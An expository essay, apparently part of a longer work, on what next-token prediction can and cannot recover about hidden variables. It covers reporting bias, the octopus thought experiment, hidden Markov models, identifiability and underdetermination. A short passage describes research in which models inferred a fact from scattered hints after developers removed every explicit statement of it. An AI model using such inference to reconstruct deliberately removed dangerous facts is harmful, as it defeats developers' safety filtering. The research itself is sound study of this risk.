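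Let π be the predictor's probability, given the symbols so far, that the alternating regime will produce the next one. The alternating symbol then has probability

π × 1 + (1 − π) × 1/2 = (1 + π) / 2

Suppose the source keeps its regime with probability 0.95 and the two regimes are equally likely at the start. Seven alternations in a row raise π to 0.9. The ideal predictor then gives the alternating symbol a probability of 0.95, and its prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the source is actually in the coin regime, the true entropy is 1 bit. Corielli calls the 0.71-bit difference a sufficiency gap and describes the predictor as "overconfident".

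That description is true only when the coin regime is in force. Across all the cases in which the predictor reaches a π of 0.9, the source is alternating in 90%, and the alternating symbol always follows. In the other 10%, the coin regime is in force and that symbol follows half the time. Overall, it follows 95% of the time, as predicted, so the predictor is calibrated. When the source is alternating, the 95% prediction is too low, because the other symbol cannot occur.

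Corielli's gap also differs from the average extra log loss. In the coin regime, the extra log loss is 1.20 bits, because the predictor gives a probability of only 0.05 to a symbol that occurs half the time. In the alternating regime, it is 0.07 bits. The average, weighted by how often each regime is in force, is 0.19 bits, which is the conditional mutual information for this history. Corielli's gap is 0.71 bits in the coin regime and −0.29 bits in the alternating regime, and its weighted average is −0.19 bits. The negative average means that someone who knew the regime would, on average, be more certain than the predictor. Corielli makes a similar distinction: a model's confidence can be calibrated to past text but miscalibrated to the actual state of the world.

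Calibration is little help to someone who needs a single answer about an unusual case, especially if those are the cases where mistakes do serious harm. Corielli contrasts a wrong line in a poem with a wrong medical recommendation. Log loss is the same for both if the model gave the right words the same probability.

In this model the mistake rarely lasts long, because a fair coin produces a repeat after two symbols on average. The first repeated symbol proves that the coin regime was active, and π drops to 0.05 for the next symbol. A language model that has misjudged its user's circumstances may get no evidence this clear in a whole conversation.

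### Adding a signal, and why temperature does not help

A predictor can do better if something outside the text provides information about the regime. Corielli represents search results, software tools and human reviewers by a signal that names the true regime with probability γ, which he calls its fidelity. If the signal says "coin", Bayes' rule changes π to

q = (1 − γ)π / [(1 − γ)π + γ(1 − π)]

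When π is 0.9 and γ is 0.95, q is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. The probability of the alternating symbol falls from 0.95 to 0.66, and the entropy of the prediction rises to 0.92 bits. In the coin regime, the gap shrinks from 0.71 to about 0.08 bits.

It is easier to see in terms of odds when a signal changes the predictor's mind. Before the signal, the odds are π to 1 − π in favor of alternation, or 9 to 1. A report of "coin" multiplies the odds in favor of the coin by γ / (1 − γ), or 19. The coin regime becomes more likely than the alternating one when

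γ / (1 − γ) > π / (1 − π)

which is true exactly when γ is greater than π. A signal that is right 80% of the time would leave alternation ahead by 9 to 4. It would still be useful, since any signal with a fidelity above 1/2 moves the prediction in the right direction. Only a signal that is never wrong closes the gap completely.

The remaining 0.32 is appropriate. Given this history, the signal reads "coin" 14% of the time, and about a third of those readings are false alarms. Averaged over both possible readings, the signal reduces the extra log loss from 0.19 to about 0.05 bits.

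These calculations assume that the predictor has learned what the signal means, which Corielli distinguishes from the information the signal carries. A warning in an unfamiliar format could be enough for a statistician to answer the question, yet have no effect on a model whose training data contained no such warnings.

Temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied, cannot replace a signal of which regime is in force. The program that applies it has no information about the regime, so it changes the prediction in the same way in both. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 2 turns the predictor's 0.95 into 0.81. That is closer to the true probability in the coin regime, but in the alternating regime it raises the chance of producing an impossible symbol from 5% to 19%. The average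 log loss over both regimes rises from 0.29 to 0.40 bits, because 0.95 was already the correct probability given the history. A low temperature makes errors rarer in the alternating regime but worsens the overconfidence in the coin regime.

The model's confidence does not reveal the problem either, because a predicted probability of 0.95 could come from uncertainty between two regimes or from a single source that alternates 95% of the time.

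### How much the text reveals

Hidden variables differ in how much evidence of them reaches the text. Some are legible, which means that the context settles their value even though no one states it. Few authors announce that they are writing in Italian, but a reader knows after a few words. The average extra log loss from not being told such a variable is zero, because

I(next; Z | context) ≤ H(Z | context)

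The right-hand side is the uncertainty about Z that remains once the context is known. Corielli considers programming a favorable field for language models because earlier code, error messages and test results record much of what determines the next line, which reduces this uncertainty.

Other variables leave no trace in the data. Dalla Riva calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if every context leads to the same next-token probabilities in both. If the reporter's wording never depends on the tide, high-tide and low-tide days are equivalent in this sense. No archive of these reports, however long, contains any evidence about the tide, even though anyone on the pier can see it.

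Not knowing the tide doesn't raise the model's loss, because the tide doesn't affect the next word. An average extra log loss of zero can therefore mean either that the context reveals a variable or that the text doesn't depend on it, so the loss alone doesn't show whether the model has worked out the variable's value.

Between the extremes are partly legible variables, which affect the text but whose values remain uncertain given the context. For example, seven alternations raise the probability of Corielli's alternating regime only to 0.9. The harbor sky influences the first word of the report, but nothing before that word gives any sign of it. Variables make prediction worse only if they are partly legible or become legible after the word they influence.

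Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure partial legibility for one kind of hidden variable, the meaning a speaker intends. They divide the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

H(meaning | utterance) = H(meaning | utterance, situation) + I(meaning; situation | utterance)

The uncertainty about a speaker's meaning, given only the utterance, is the sum of two terms. The first is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who is present. The second is what the situation tells that listener beyond the words. The situation covers everything except the utterance, including who is speaking and what has already been said. Fano's inequality turns the total uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. For example, if there are ten possible meanings and the utterance leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, no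 decoding method can be right more than about 66% of the time. The limit applies even to a model trained on infinite text, as long as it receives only the utterance.

One of their tests uses Mandarin Chinese, in which speakers may leave out a pronoun that the listener can infer. After dinner, someone can ask "have chewing gum?" and the listener understands that "you" is missing. Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, 20.3% of them without the pronoun, and trained a small network to identify the intended pronoun from the internal activations of several language models. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85% of the time, which implies that it is right about a quarter of the time when the pronoun is missing. The language models did not do much better, including those also trained on images, and all of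 them scored below the theoretical limit of about 93%.

The limit is less certain than the theorem behind it. Cheng and Cotterell count only thirteen forms of utterance in this task, twelve with different pronouns and one with the pronoun missing. If their estimate uses nothing else, clues in the rest of the sentence could raise the limit. The models also received each line of dialogue on its own. A model given the whole script would also have the earlier lines, which they classify as part of the situation. How well a model can infer a variable therefore depends on how much text it receives.

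The other natural-language test used a game in which two people see the same three color chips and one describes a chip for the other to pick. "Darkish red" may be enough to identify one of the three chips, but it fits many shades. Across 38,975 successful rounds, the estimated chance of recovering the color from the words alone, within a fixed tolerance, was at most 70%.

### What people leave out

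In both tests, speakers left out what their listeners could already see or infer. This is an example of what researchers call reporting bias. People seldom state the obvious, so how often a text mentions something is a poor guide to how common it is.

Suppose the harbor reporter starts to mention the tide, but mostly when it is unusual. One tide in fifty is unusual, and the reporter mentions nine out of ten of those but only one in a thousand ordinary tides. About 95% of the tides in the archive are then unusual, although 98% of all tides are ordinary. A model trained on this archive correctly predicts that the word "tide" will usually appear with a description of something unusual. Someone who asked the model what the tide is normally like might get a badly misleading answer.

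A reader who knows the reporter's habits can correct for omissions. If a report doesn't mention the tide, the reader can infer that the tide was ordinary with a probability of about 99.8%. But the reader can't learn those habits from the archive alone, because a town with more unusual tides and a less attentive reporter could produce the same reports. Choosing between these explanations requires other information about tides or reporters.

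Large collections of text often contain facts that some writers leave out as obvious, because other writers think them worth explaining. A tide table, a physics textbook or a visitor's letter may state what local people never mention. Reporting bias therefore does most harm when everyone who writes about a subject takes the same thing for granted.

### The octopus and the programmer

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus listens in on two people who exchange messages through an undersea cable. It learns the patterns in the messages but never sees the things on land that they describe. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not replace one of the speakers without the other noticing, because meaning depends on what speakers intend and on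 the world outside the language.

According to the information formula, the answer depends on the subject of the conversation. When the right reply follows from earlier messages, the octopus can reply as well as anyone. It does worse when the right reply depends on something on land that the earlier messages did not reveal. Even then, it can give each plausible reply with the correct frequency, just as the harbor model writes "rain" on 70% of mornings. That could be enough to avoid suspicion in small talk, but not to give useful advice about an object in front of the other speaker. Bender and Koller would also object that producing the right replies is not the same as understanding them, a philosophical point that the formula does not address.

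One argument about computer programs is that source code alone contains no information about what the code does when it runs. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests, such as one that sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3. Because programmers usually write assertions that are true, a large archive of code indirectly shows how programs behave.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines whether assertions about which expressions are equal give a learner enough information. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program and always receives the correct answer, which is more help than any archive could give. It must then represent each expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal.

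The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. Given "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does. It records that string's position as the meaning of "2+6". The expression "8" leads to the same position, so the learner can identify the two as equal without being shown eight objects.

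The learner can fail if an expression's value depends on its surroundings. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains some number n and a function that checks whether n is less than M. Suppose the function returned "true" for every n the learner tried. M could be infinite or just above the largest of these. The learner has to settle on a representation after finitely many questions, and for a large enough n, that representation will be wrong in one of the two cases.

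This obstacle is weaker than it may appear. A learner that can revise its answer can assume that M is infinite until some n gives "false". Whatever M is, the learner will be right from some point on, although it can never be sure that it has reached that point. Merrill and colleagues also note that if n has an upper limit, the number of questions the learner needs to ask grows only with the logarithm of that limit. In addition, the theorem requires the learner to be right for every n, whereas log loss would barely penalize errors on numbers that almost never occur.

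The theorem also doesn't cover the octopus's main problem, because in Merrill and colleagues' framework the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, not on the outside world. They expect dependence on the world to make learning even harder but do not prove it. Cheng and Cotterell's limits do account for the speaker's situation. They concern how often a listener can be right, which is closer to the question of how well a language model can predict.

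### Traces spread across many documents

A large collection of documents can fully reveal a variable that is barely discernible in any one of them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can infer variables from such collections. The practical concern was that a model might still infer a dangerous fact from scattered hints after a developer had removed every statement of it from the training data.

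In the main experiment of "Connecting the Dots", researchers gave five famous cities meaningless names. Paris, for example, became "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on documents that stated only distances and directions between these places and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer, and the distances contained some random error. No document named the hidden city. A single distance places it somewhere on a large circle, two distances usually leave two possible points, and a third usually decides between them.

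The training set had 5,045 documents for each hidden city. After training, Treutlein and colleagues asked the models which city each name stood for, with none of the documents in the prompt. The correct city had an average probability of 56% across ten trained models. When the researchers asked which food people commonly eat there, with foods from neighboring countries as the wrong options, the correct answer had a probability of 57%. The training documents did not mention food, so a model had to combine the inferred location with information from its earlier training.

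Four other tasks gave similar but uneven results. In one, models saw only the results of individual tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models seldom stated the bias correctly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the 80% answer a higher probability. From those probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin had been used for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Models also wrote correct definitions of simple mathematical functions after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

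Treutlein and colleagues consider it unlikely that the models remembered the documents and worked out the answer only when asked. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks when they placed up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt and did not let it reason step by step. This suggests that the inference took place during training.

Models are less reliable when the hidden structure has no name in the data. In one task, two unnamed functions alternated in producing the outputs. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but identified the pair of functions only somewhat more often than chance. A model can therefore use a hidden structure to predict well without being able to describe it.

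Researchers have reported similar inferences about other hidden variables. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models can describe a behavior they were trained to show, even though no one had described it to them. It also reviews earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when the training data contained indirect evidence of which were reliable.

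Treutlein and colleagues' result is consistent with the limits on partly legible variables. City 50337 was the same place in all 5,045 documents, so each document added evidence about one fixed fact. The harbor sky changes every morning, so yesterday's report is weak evidence about today's sky. More reports can teach a model how often "rain" appears, but not whether the sky is dark this morning. Similarly, a thousand tosses of a coin reveal its bias but leave the next toss as uncertain as before. Unlimited data can therefore reveal fixed facts that leave enough traces, but it doesn't help a model infer circumstances that change between documents and leave no trace in the current context.

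The models also started with a great deal of relevant knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about where the known cities are and what people eat in France. A model trained only on distances between meaningless names could at best produce a map of the points, with no way to identify any of them as Paris.

Theoretical work on this question usually assumes that hidden variables leave traces in the data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies whether next-token prediction can recover the concepts behind a text, up to differences that cannot be determined from the data. In its model, hidden concepts generate the tokens, so a circumstance that never affects the text is not among the concepts to recover.

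### Inferring from success that little is missing

Language models may perform so well because the text usually contains whatever matters. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch defends a view like this in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). He compares training to an experimental method for finding causes, in which experimenters change one circumstance at a time and watch for a difference in the result. The method works only if no other relevant circumstance changes meanwhile. For language models, Pietsch takes this to mean that circumstances outside the text are either irrelevant to the next token or already reflected in the earlier tokens. He admits that this assumption sometimes fails, for example when a user phrases a question poorly, but argues that the models' success justifies it in retrospect.

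If success means a low loss, the inference does not follow. The harbor model has the lowest loss that any text-only model could have, yet the sky still makes a difference of 0.41 bits per report. Pietsch also gives a weaker form of the assumption, which requires only that the earlier text determine fairly stable probabilities for the next token. The harbor archive meets this condition, since "rain" reliably has a probability of 0.7. But the probabilities can be stable no matter how many relevant circumstances the text leaves out.

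Correct answers to questions about the world are better evidence for Pietsch's assumption. If a model reliably translates a word correctly or finds the error in a program, its context and training data must have contained enough information for the task. This supports the assumption for questions of that type, but not for a question about what is wrong with a particular patient, where the answer may depend on a symptom nobody wrote down. An average over many questions can hide such cases when most of the questions are easy to answer from text.

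In one of Pietsch's examples, rain makes a street wet, and people in raincoats are present in 95% of cases. Pietsch argues that training should teach a model to predict wet streets from rain and ignore the raincoats, because relying on them would cause errors. That is correct if the text mentions the rain. If it mentions only the raincoats, they are the best available clue, and a model that ignored them would have a higher loss. Relying on them doesn't harm prediction, but it could mislead anyone who wants to know whether handing out raincoats would make the street wet.

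Researchers can test the assumption for any circumstance they can record. They train one model on the text alone and another on the same text with the circumstance added, then compare the losses on new documents. With enough data and successful training, the difference approaches the conditional mutual information. If the difference stays near zero, the circumstance adds little predictive information beyond the original context. In the harbor town, a note on the sky at the top of each report would lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.47 bits.

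## Different processes that produce the same sequences

Comparing losses with and without a note on the sky works only if somebody can record the sky. Suppose a machine in a sealed box prints H or T once a second, and anyone studying it can see only the printout. The machine might toss a single fair coin each time. Or it might hold a silver coin and a copper coin, both fair, toss one of them each second, and switch to the other with probability 1/10 after each toss. Unlike the first machine, the second has a hidden state and a rule for changing it. Yet both give every sequence of n letters the probability 1/2ⁿ, so a printout of any length is equally likely under either.

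The distribution of the observed sequences is consistent with either number of coins, so the number of coins is not identifiable. The switching rate is not identifiable either, since it could equally be 9/10. As with the reporter and the weighted coin, this ambiguity does not make predictions worse.

Both machines are hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a visible symbol at each step. (The one-coin machine has only one state.) Corielli's source with its two regimes is another. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*, describe such a model by a table of probabilities. The entry T(i, x, j) is the probability that a machine in state i prints the symbol x and moves to state j. Multiplying entries along a path through the states gives the probability of that path, and the probability of a sequence is the sum over all paths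 that could have printed it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ π(s₀) × T(s₀, x₁, s₁) × … × T(sₙ₋₁, xₙ, sₙ)

Here π(s₀) is the long-run share of time the machine spends in the starting state. The printout reflects only the sums, and many different tables produce the same sums. Travers and Crutchfield point out that if one hidden Markov model generates a process, infinitely many others do too, even when models that differ only in the names of their states count as one.

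Some of these rivals simply have more states than they need. One example in the same paper is a four-state machine that prints a 1 at every other step and a random symbol in between. Its states form two pairs, and both states in a pair give the same probabilities to everything that can follow, so a two-state machine can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. Removing such duplicates doesn't always recover the real mechanism.

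### Two states and an unlimited count

The "simple nonunifilar source" is a machine with two states, A and B. In A it always prints 1, and then either stays in A or moves to B. In B it either prints 1 and stays, or prints 0 and returns to A. Each choice has probability 1/2. The output consists of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. "Nonunifilar" means that the current state and the printed symbol don't always determine the next state. For example, after printing a 1 in A, the machine could be in either state.

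After a 0, the machine is certainly in A. Suppose n 1s have followed. The machine may have stayed in A throughout, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Or it may have moved to B after any one of the n symbols and stayed there, and each of these n histories also has probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that it is now in B is therefore n/(n + 1), and a 0 follows half the time from B:

P(next symbol is 0 | n 1s since the last 0) = n / (2(n + 1))

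For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5. The probability keeps rising toward 1/2 without repeating a value, so a perfect predictor has to keep an exact count of n, however large n gets. That requires infinitely many states, as *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) also notes, although the machine itself contains no counter.

The predictor also needs more memory than the machine. The machine spends half its time in each of its two states, so its state holds 1 bit of information. The predictor's count holds about 2.71 bits, according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014).

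In practice, a few states are enough for near-optimal prediction. A predictor that treats all runs of four or more 1s alike needs only five states, and its average log loss is about 0.00016 bits per symbol above the minimum. But it is still more like a counter that stops at four than like the machine with A and B.

Other machines print the same sequences. One counts the 1s in the current run and, after n of them, prints a 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)). Another chooses the length of each run of 1s in advance, picking length n with probability n/2ⁿ⁺¹. These machines differ in how much an observer would gain by looking inside. Given only the printout, the average uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.68 bits. Seeing whether the original machine is in A or B would reduce it to 0.5 bits, because the next symbol is certain in A and a fair toss in B. Seeing the counter wouldn't reduce it, since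 the printout already gives the count. Seeing the chosen run length would reduce it to zero. So the distribution of the printed sequences doesn't determine how much the hidden variables matter for prediction. The figure of 0.41 bits for the harbor sky came from knowing how the reporter worked.

*Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* (Ay and Crutchfield, 2004) describes an extreme case called the "shift generator". It starts with the entire infinite sequence already written down, and at each step it prints the first remaining symbol and deletes it. If the starting sequence is drawn at random with the right probabilities, the shift generator can generate any process. No amount of output can therefore show whether chance operates at every step or only once, at the beginning.

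### Belief states and the smallest predictor

The probability n/(n + 1) belongs to a belief state, meaning an observer's probabilities over the hidden states given the sequence so far. Someone who knows the machine's table can update the belief state after each symbol. If b(i) is the current probability of state i, then after the symbol x

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / Σᵢ,ₖ b(i) T(i, x, k)

The numerator is the probability of printing x and arriving in state j, and the denominator is the total probability of printing x. The belief state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else. Researchers have looked for belief states inside trained networks. A machine can have far more belief states than hidden states. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses a small machine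 called "mess3" whose ideal predictor has uncountably many states.

A belief state is defined for a particular generator, whereas the epsilon-machine depends only on the probability distribution of the observed sequences. Its states, called causal states, are groups of pasts. Two pasts belong to the same group if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. The current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state, a property called unifilarity. For the source with states A and B, the causal states are "no 1s since the last 0", "one 1 since the last 0", and so on. For the sealed box, all pasts belong to a single causal state, however many coins the box contains.

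Travers and Crutchfield prove that the ε-machine is unique for stationary, ergodic processes with finitely many groups of pasts. They consider connected machines that meet two conditions: the machine is unifilar, and no two of its states give the same probabilities to all futures. An observer who knows such a machine's table soon becomes nearly certain of its state. After t symbols, the chance that the observer's remaining doubt exceeds αᵗ is at most K × αᵗ, for some constants K and α with α below 1. Each state therefore corresponds to one group of pasts. These groups depend only on the observed law, so any two such machines that generate the same process are identical except for the names of their states. Uniqueness fails if either condition is dropped. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) adds that the ε-machine has the fewest states of any unifilar machine for the process.

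But a unique predictor need not be the generator. The ε-machine is unique among machines whose state an observer can work out from a long enough printout. A real mechanism may not be of that kind, and the machine with A and B isn't. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that nonunifilar machines can be much smaller than the ε-machine, and that nobody had found a standard way to single out one of them. The ε-machine captures all of a source's internal structure that affects the sequences, but not the rest, although Ay and Crutchfield write that it captures all of the internal structure and the term "causal state" suggests the same. Even if the ε-machine's states keep a count, the real mechanism may contain no counter.

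### When the observed law determines the hidden structure

Some hidden structure is identifiable, and *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives a general method for proving it. In the harbor town, the first word of the daily report supplies one number, 0.7, but the hidden structure has three unknowns: the share of dark mornings and the reporter's rate of writing "rain" under each sky. Now suppose a lighthouse keeper and a ferry captain also write "rain" or "dry" each morning, and each of the three witnesses responds only to the sky. There are then seven unknowns: the share of dark mornings and two rates for each witness. The eight possible combinations of words supply seven independent numbers, since their probabilities add up to 1.

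Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem implies that these numbers determine all seven unknowns, except for which sky is called "dark" and which "bright", as long as both skies occur and each witness's rate differs between them. Two witnesses would not be enough, since they supply three numbers for five unknowns. Having at least as many numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, however. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent numbers, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns produce the same distribution.

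In a hidden Markov model where the current state fixes the probabilities of the current symbol, the earlier symbols, the current symbol and the later symbols are independent of one another given that state. These three independent groups of symbols make the parameters generically identifiable, again up to relabeling. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters picked at random from a continuous range would almost surely avoid them. The box with two fair coins is an exception that a designer could build on purpose.

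The method assumes that the number of hidden states is known. If it isn't, splitting a state into identical copies always gives another process that produces the same sequences. The structure is also hard to recover when a process is close to an exception. If the silver coin lands heads 51% of the time and the copper coin 49%, the structure is identifiable, but its most direct sign is that successive tosses match 50.016% of the time instead of 50%. It takes about ten million tosses for that excess to be as large as the random variation.

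### Concepts behind the next token

*I Predict Therefore I Am* attempts a similar result for the hidden concepts behind a text, such as topic or sentiment. It assumes that the context affects the next token only through them. A trained network turns a context x into a list of numbers f(x), its representation of x, and has a similar list g(y) for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the network's predictions are exactly right, then

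f(x) = A × [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + b + error

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a table of fixed weights, and b is a constant list. Apart from the error, the representation is a linear function of the log probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the concepts.

The formula requires the tokens' lists to be diverse enough to span the whole space of representations. The error becomes small if the context and next token together almost completely reveal the concepts, and if a single token on its own barely changes the concepts' probabilities. A further condition limits how much the choice of token can change those probabilities once the context is known. But A is built from the changes that single tokens cause on their own, which must be small, so the part of the representation that the formula explains may shrink along with the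 error. The result is informative only if the error shrinks faster.

The result is also much looser than relabeling. It does not determine A from the text, and in general A cannot be reversed to recover the probabilities. For example, thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, and a representation with a few thousand entries cannot preserve a billion separate numbers. The theorem also does not select one set of concepts. If two different sets could have generated the same text and both satisfy the assumptions, the formula holds for both.

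The paper tested a consequence of the formula on real language models, using 27 pairs of expressions that each differ in one concept. For each pair, it compared the direction in which the representation changes with the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect the change. In the Llama 2 and Pythia models, the two directions matched closely for the same concept and overlapped much less for different ones. This supports the view that models represent these concepts linearly. However, both directions came from the same pairs, which made some agreement likely. People had also chosen the concepts in advance, so the test could not show that these concepts are the variables that generated the text.

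### Networks with the same predictions

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) examines what two networks with identical predictions have in common, without making assumptions about hidden concepts. Their representations can differ, since doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) changes no prediction. The paper proves that two networks agree on every possible context exactly when an invertible linear transformation (one that can be undone, such as a rotation or a stretch) relates the parts of their representations that affect the predictions. The other parts can differ in any way.

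As a result, if one network has certain linear properties, every network with the same predictions has them too. Suppose a weighted sum of the entries in f(x) reveals how a network would answer if someone added the question "Is the text written in English?" after the text. Under the theorem's conditions, every network with the same predictions has such a weighted sum. An investigator who finds one has therefore learned something about the distribution the networks share, not just about an accident of training. But the investigator still can't tell which of two processes with the same observed law generated the data, because a network trained on the sealed box's printout would learn the same distribution from either machine.

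The theorem requires agreement on all contexts, including those that never occur in the training data. Marconato and colleagues also acknowledge that such networks give every text a nonzero probability, so they cannot exactly match a source that never produces certain texts.

Two networks can make almost identical predictions even though no linear transformation relates their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two networks in which each input's representation lies close to the direction of the vector for its correct answer. The second network arranges the answer vectors differently and moves the input representations to match. When the answer vectors are long enough, both networks give the correct answer a probability near 1, so the KL divergence between their predictions can be made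 arbitrarily small. The paper also reports a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

This construction relies on near-certain answers. Text often allows several plausible continuations, and matching their exact probabilities restricts how a network can arrange its representations, so the effect may be weaker in language models. Networks may also be more alike in practice than the theorems require. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers repeatedly find a kind of parallel structure in language models that their theorem does not guarantee. They suggest inductive bias as one explanation, meaning a tendency of the architecture or training algorithm to produce some solutions rather than others.

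### The argument from underdetermination

Philosophers of science have long debated a general version of this problem. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. O. Quine argued that people can keep any belief in the face of contrary evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs. He later discussed theories that conflict but agree on all possible observations. Applied to sequences, the argument from such rivals runs as follows:

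1. For every hypothesis about the generating process, some rival gives the same probabilities to all sequences.
2. A sequence can support one hypothesis over another only if the two give it different probabilities.
3. Therefore, no sequence supports a hypothesis over every rival.
4. Nobody has good reason to prefer a hypothesis to a rival unless the evidence supports it over that rival.
5. Therefore, nobody has good reason to prefer any hypothesis about the generating process to all its rivals.

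For hidden Markov models, the first premise is a theorem. Scientific theories can also have natural rivals that make the same predictions, although critics often object that such rivals are artificial. Bas van Fraassen gave an example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space, but his mechanics makes the same predictions whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in that space or moves through it at a constant velocity. Van Fraassen concluded that a person can accept a theory while believing only that it is right about what people can observe. A sequence model meets a similar standard if it matches the probability distribution of the observed sequences.

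In "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied by pointing out that theories make predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, such as how an instrument works, and that people can observe more as instruments improve. Two theories that agree on every observation possible today may disagree on one that becomes possible later. They are therefore equivalent only relative to current assumptions and instruments. For instance, an X-ray of the sealed box could show whether it holds one coin or two.

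Laudan and Leplin also argued that a hypothesis can gain support from evidence it does not predict. If every other box from the same factory contains a single coin, this box probably does too, although its printout is equally likely either way. So the conclusion doesn't follow, because the third step is only about the sequences, while the fourth is about all the evidence.

These replies help researchers more than they help a model. A researcher can X-ray the box, but a model trained only on the printout can't, so it can never tell the equivalent processes apart. A model trained on a large collection of text is somewhere in between, because the text may include the factory's manual as well as the printout. Even so, new instruments can't rule out every rival process, because a shift generator's prewritten sequence could already contain the readings of all future instruments.

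Kyle Stanford's version of the argument, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), does not require exact equivalence. He argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew of while failing to think of alternatives that the same evidence supported equally well. Some of those alternatives later replaced the accepted theory, so today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. One possible answer is that modern science explores alternatives more thoroughly because it has far more researchers. Solomonoff's ideal learner avoids the problem for computable laws because it includes all of them from the start, but it still has no evidence for choosing between processes that produce the same law.

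### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

One response to the fourth premise is that simplicity can be a reason to prefer a hypothesis when the evidence is neutral. Bayes' rule shows what this involves:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)]

If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, their likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the data don't change the odds between them. Suppose the two-coin machine takes 20 more bits to describe than the one-coin machine. Solomonoff's weights then favor one coin by about a million to one, both before the first toss and after every later one. A learner using these weights will predict perfectly but remain almost certain that the box contains one coin, even if it contains two.

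Which machine is simplest can also depend on how simplicity is measured. The machine with A and B has fewer states than the ε-machine for the same process, but the ε-machine is the simplest one whose state an observer can follow. Nelson Goodman's riddle about artificial predicates raises a related doubt about which descriptions count as simple.

When hypotheses make different predictions, data can overcome a preference for simplicity. Roughly, a hypothesis that takes K more bits to describe than its rival needs K bits of evidence in its favor to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, suggested that a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data in "That Alien Message" (2008), a story in which humanity decodes a short series of images from outside its universe. He wrote that a superintelligence using Bayes' rule would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the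 third webcam frame of a falling apple, though perhaps still rank it below Newtonian mechanics. He thought it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, answers that the frames do not contain enough information. Told that the first of someone's three siblings is male and the second is female, even a perfect reasoner cannot deduce the sex of the third. Similarly, three pictures of an apple are compatible with too many possible universes. The essay adds that a preference for simplicity would favor a hypothesis much simpler than a theory of gravity.

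A rough calculation supports this answer for the apple's motion. At 30 frames per second, three frames span 1/15 of a second, during which an apple dropped from rest falls about 2 centimeters. Three positions give only one estimate of its acceleration, so they cannot show whether the acceleration is constant. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion, which over 2 centimeters is less than the width of an atom. The apple's motion therefore provides practically no evidence for either theory over the other.

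The rest of the picture, including the light and the grass, contains more evidence, and Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses. But Solomonoff's learner has every computable law among its hypotheses even before the first frame. For the claim to mean more than that, general relativity would need enough weight to matter by the third frame, and most of that weight would have to come from the learner's prior. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* treats such starting preferences as built-in knowledge that must have come from somewhere. The essay then grants, for the sake of argument, that the frames might be enough in principle, and focuses on how long the inference would take.

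## Predicting an action and choosing one

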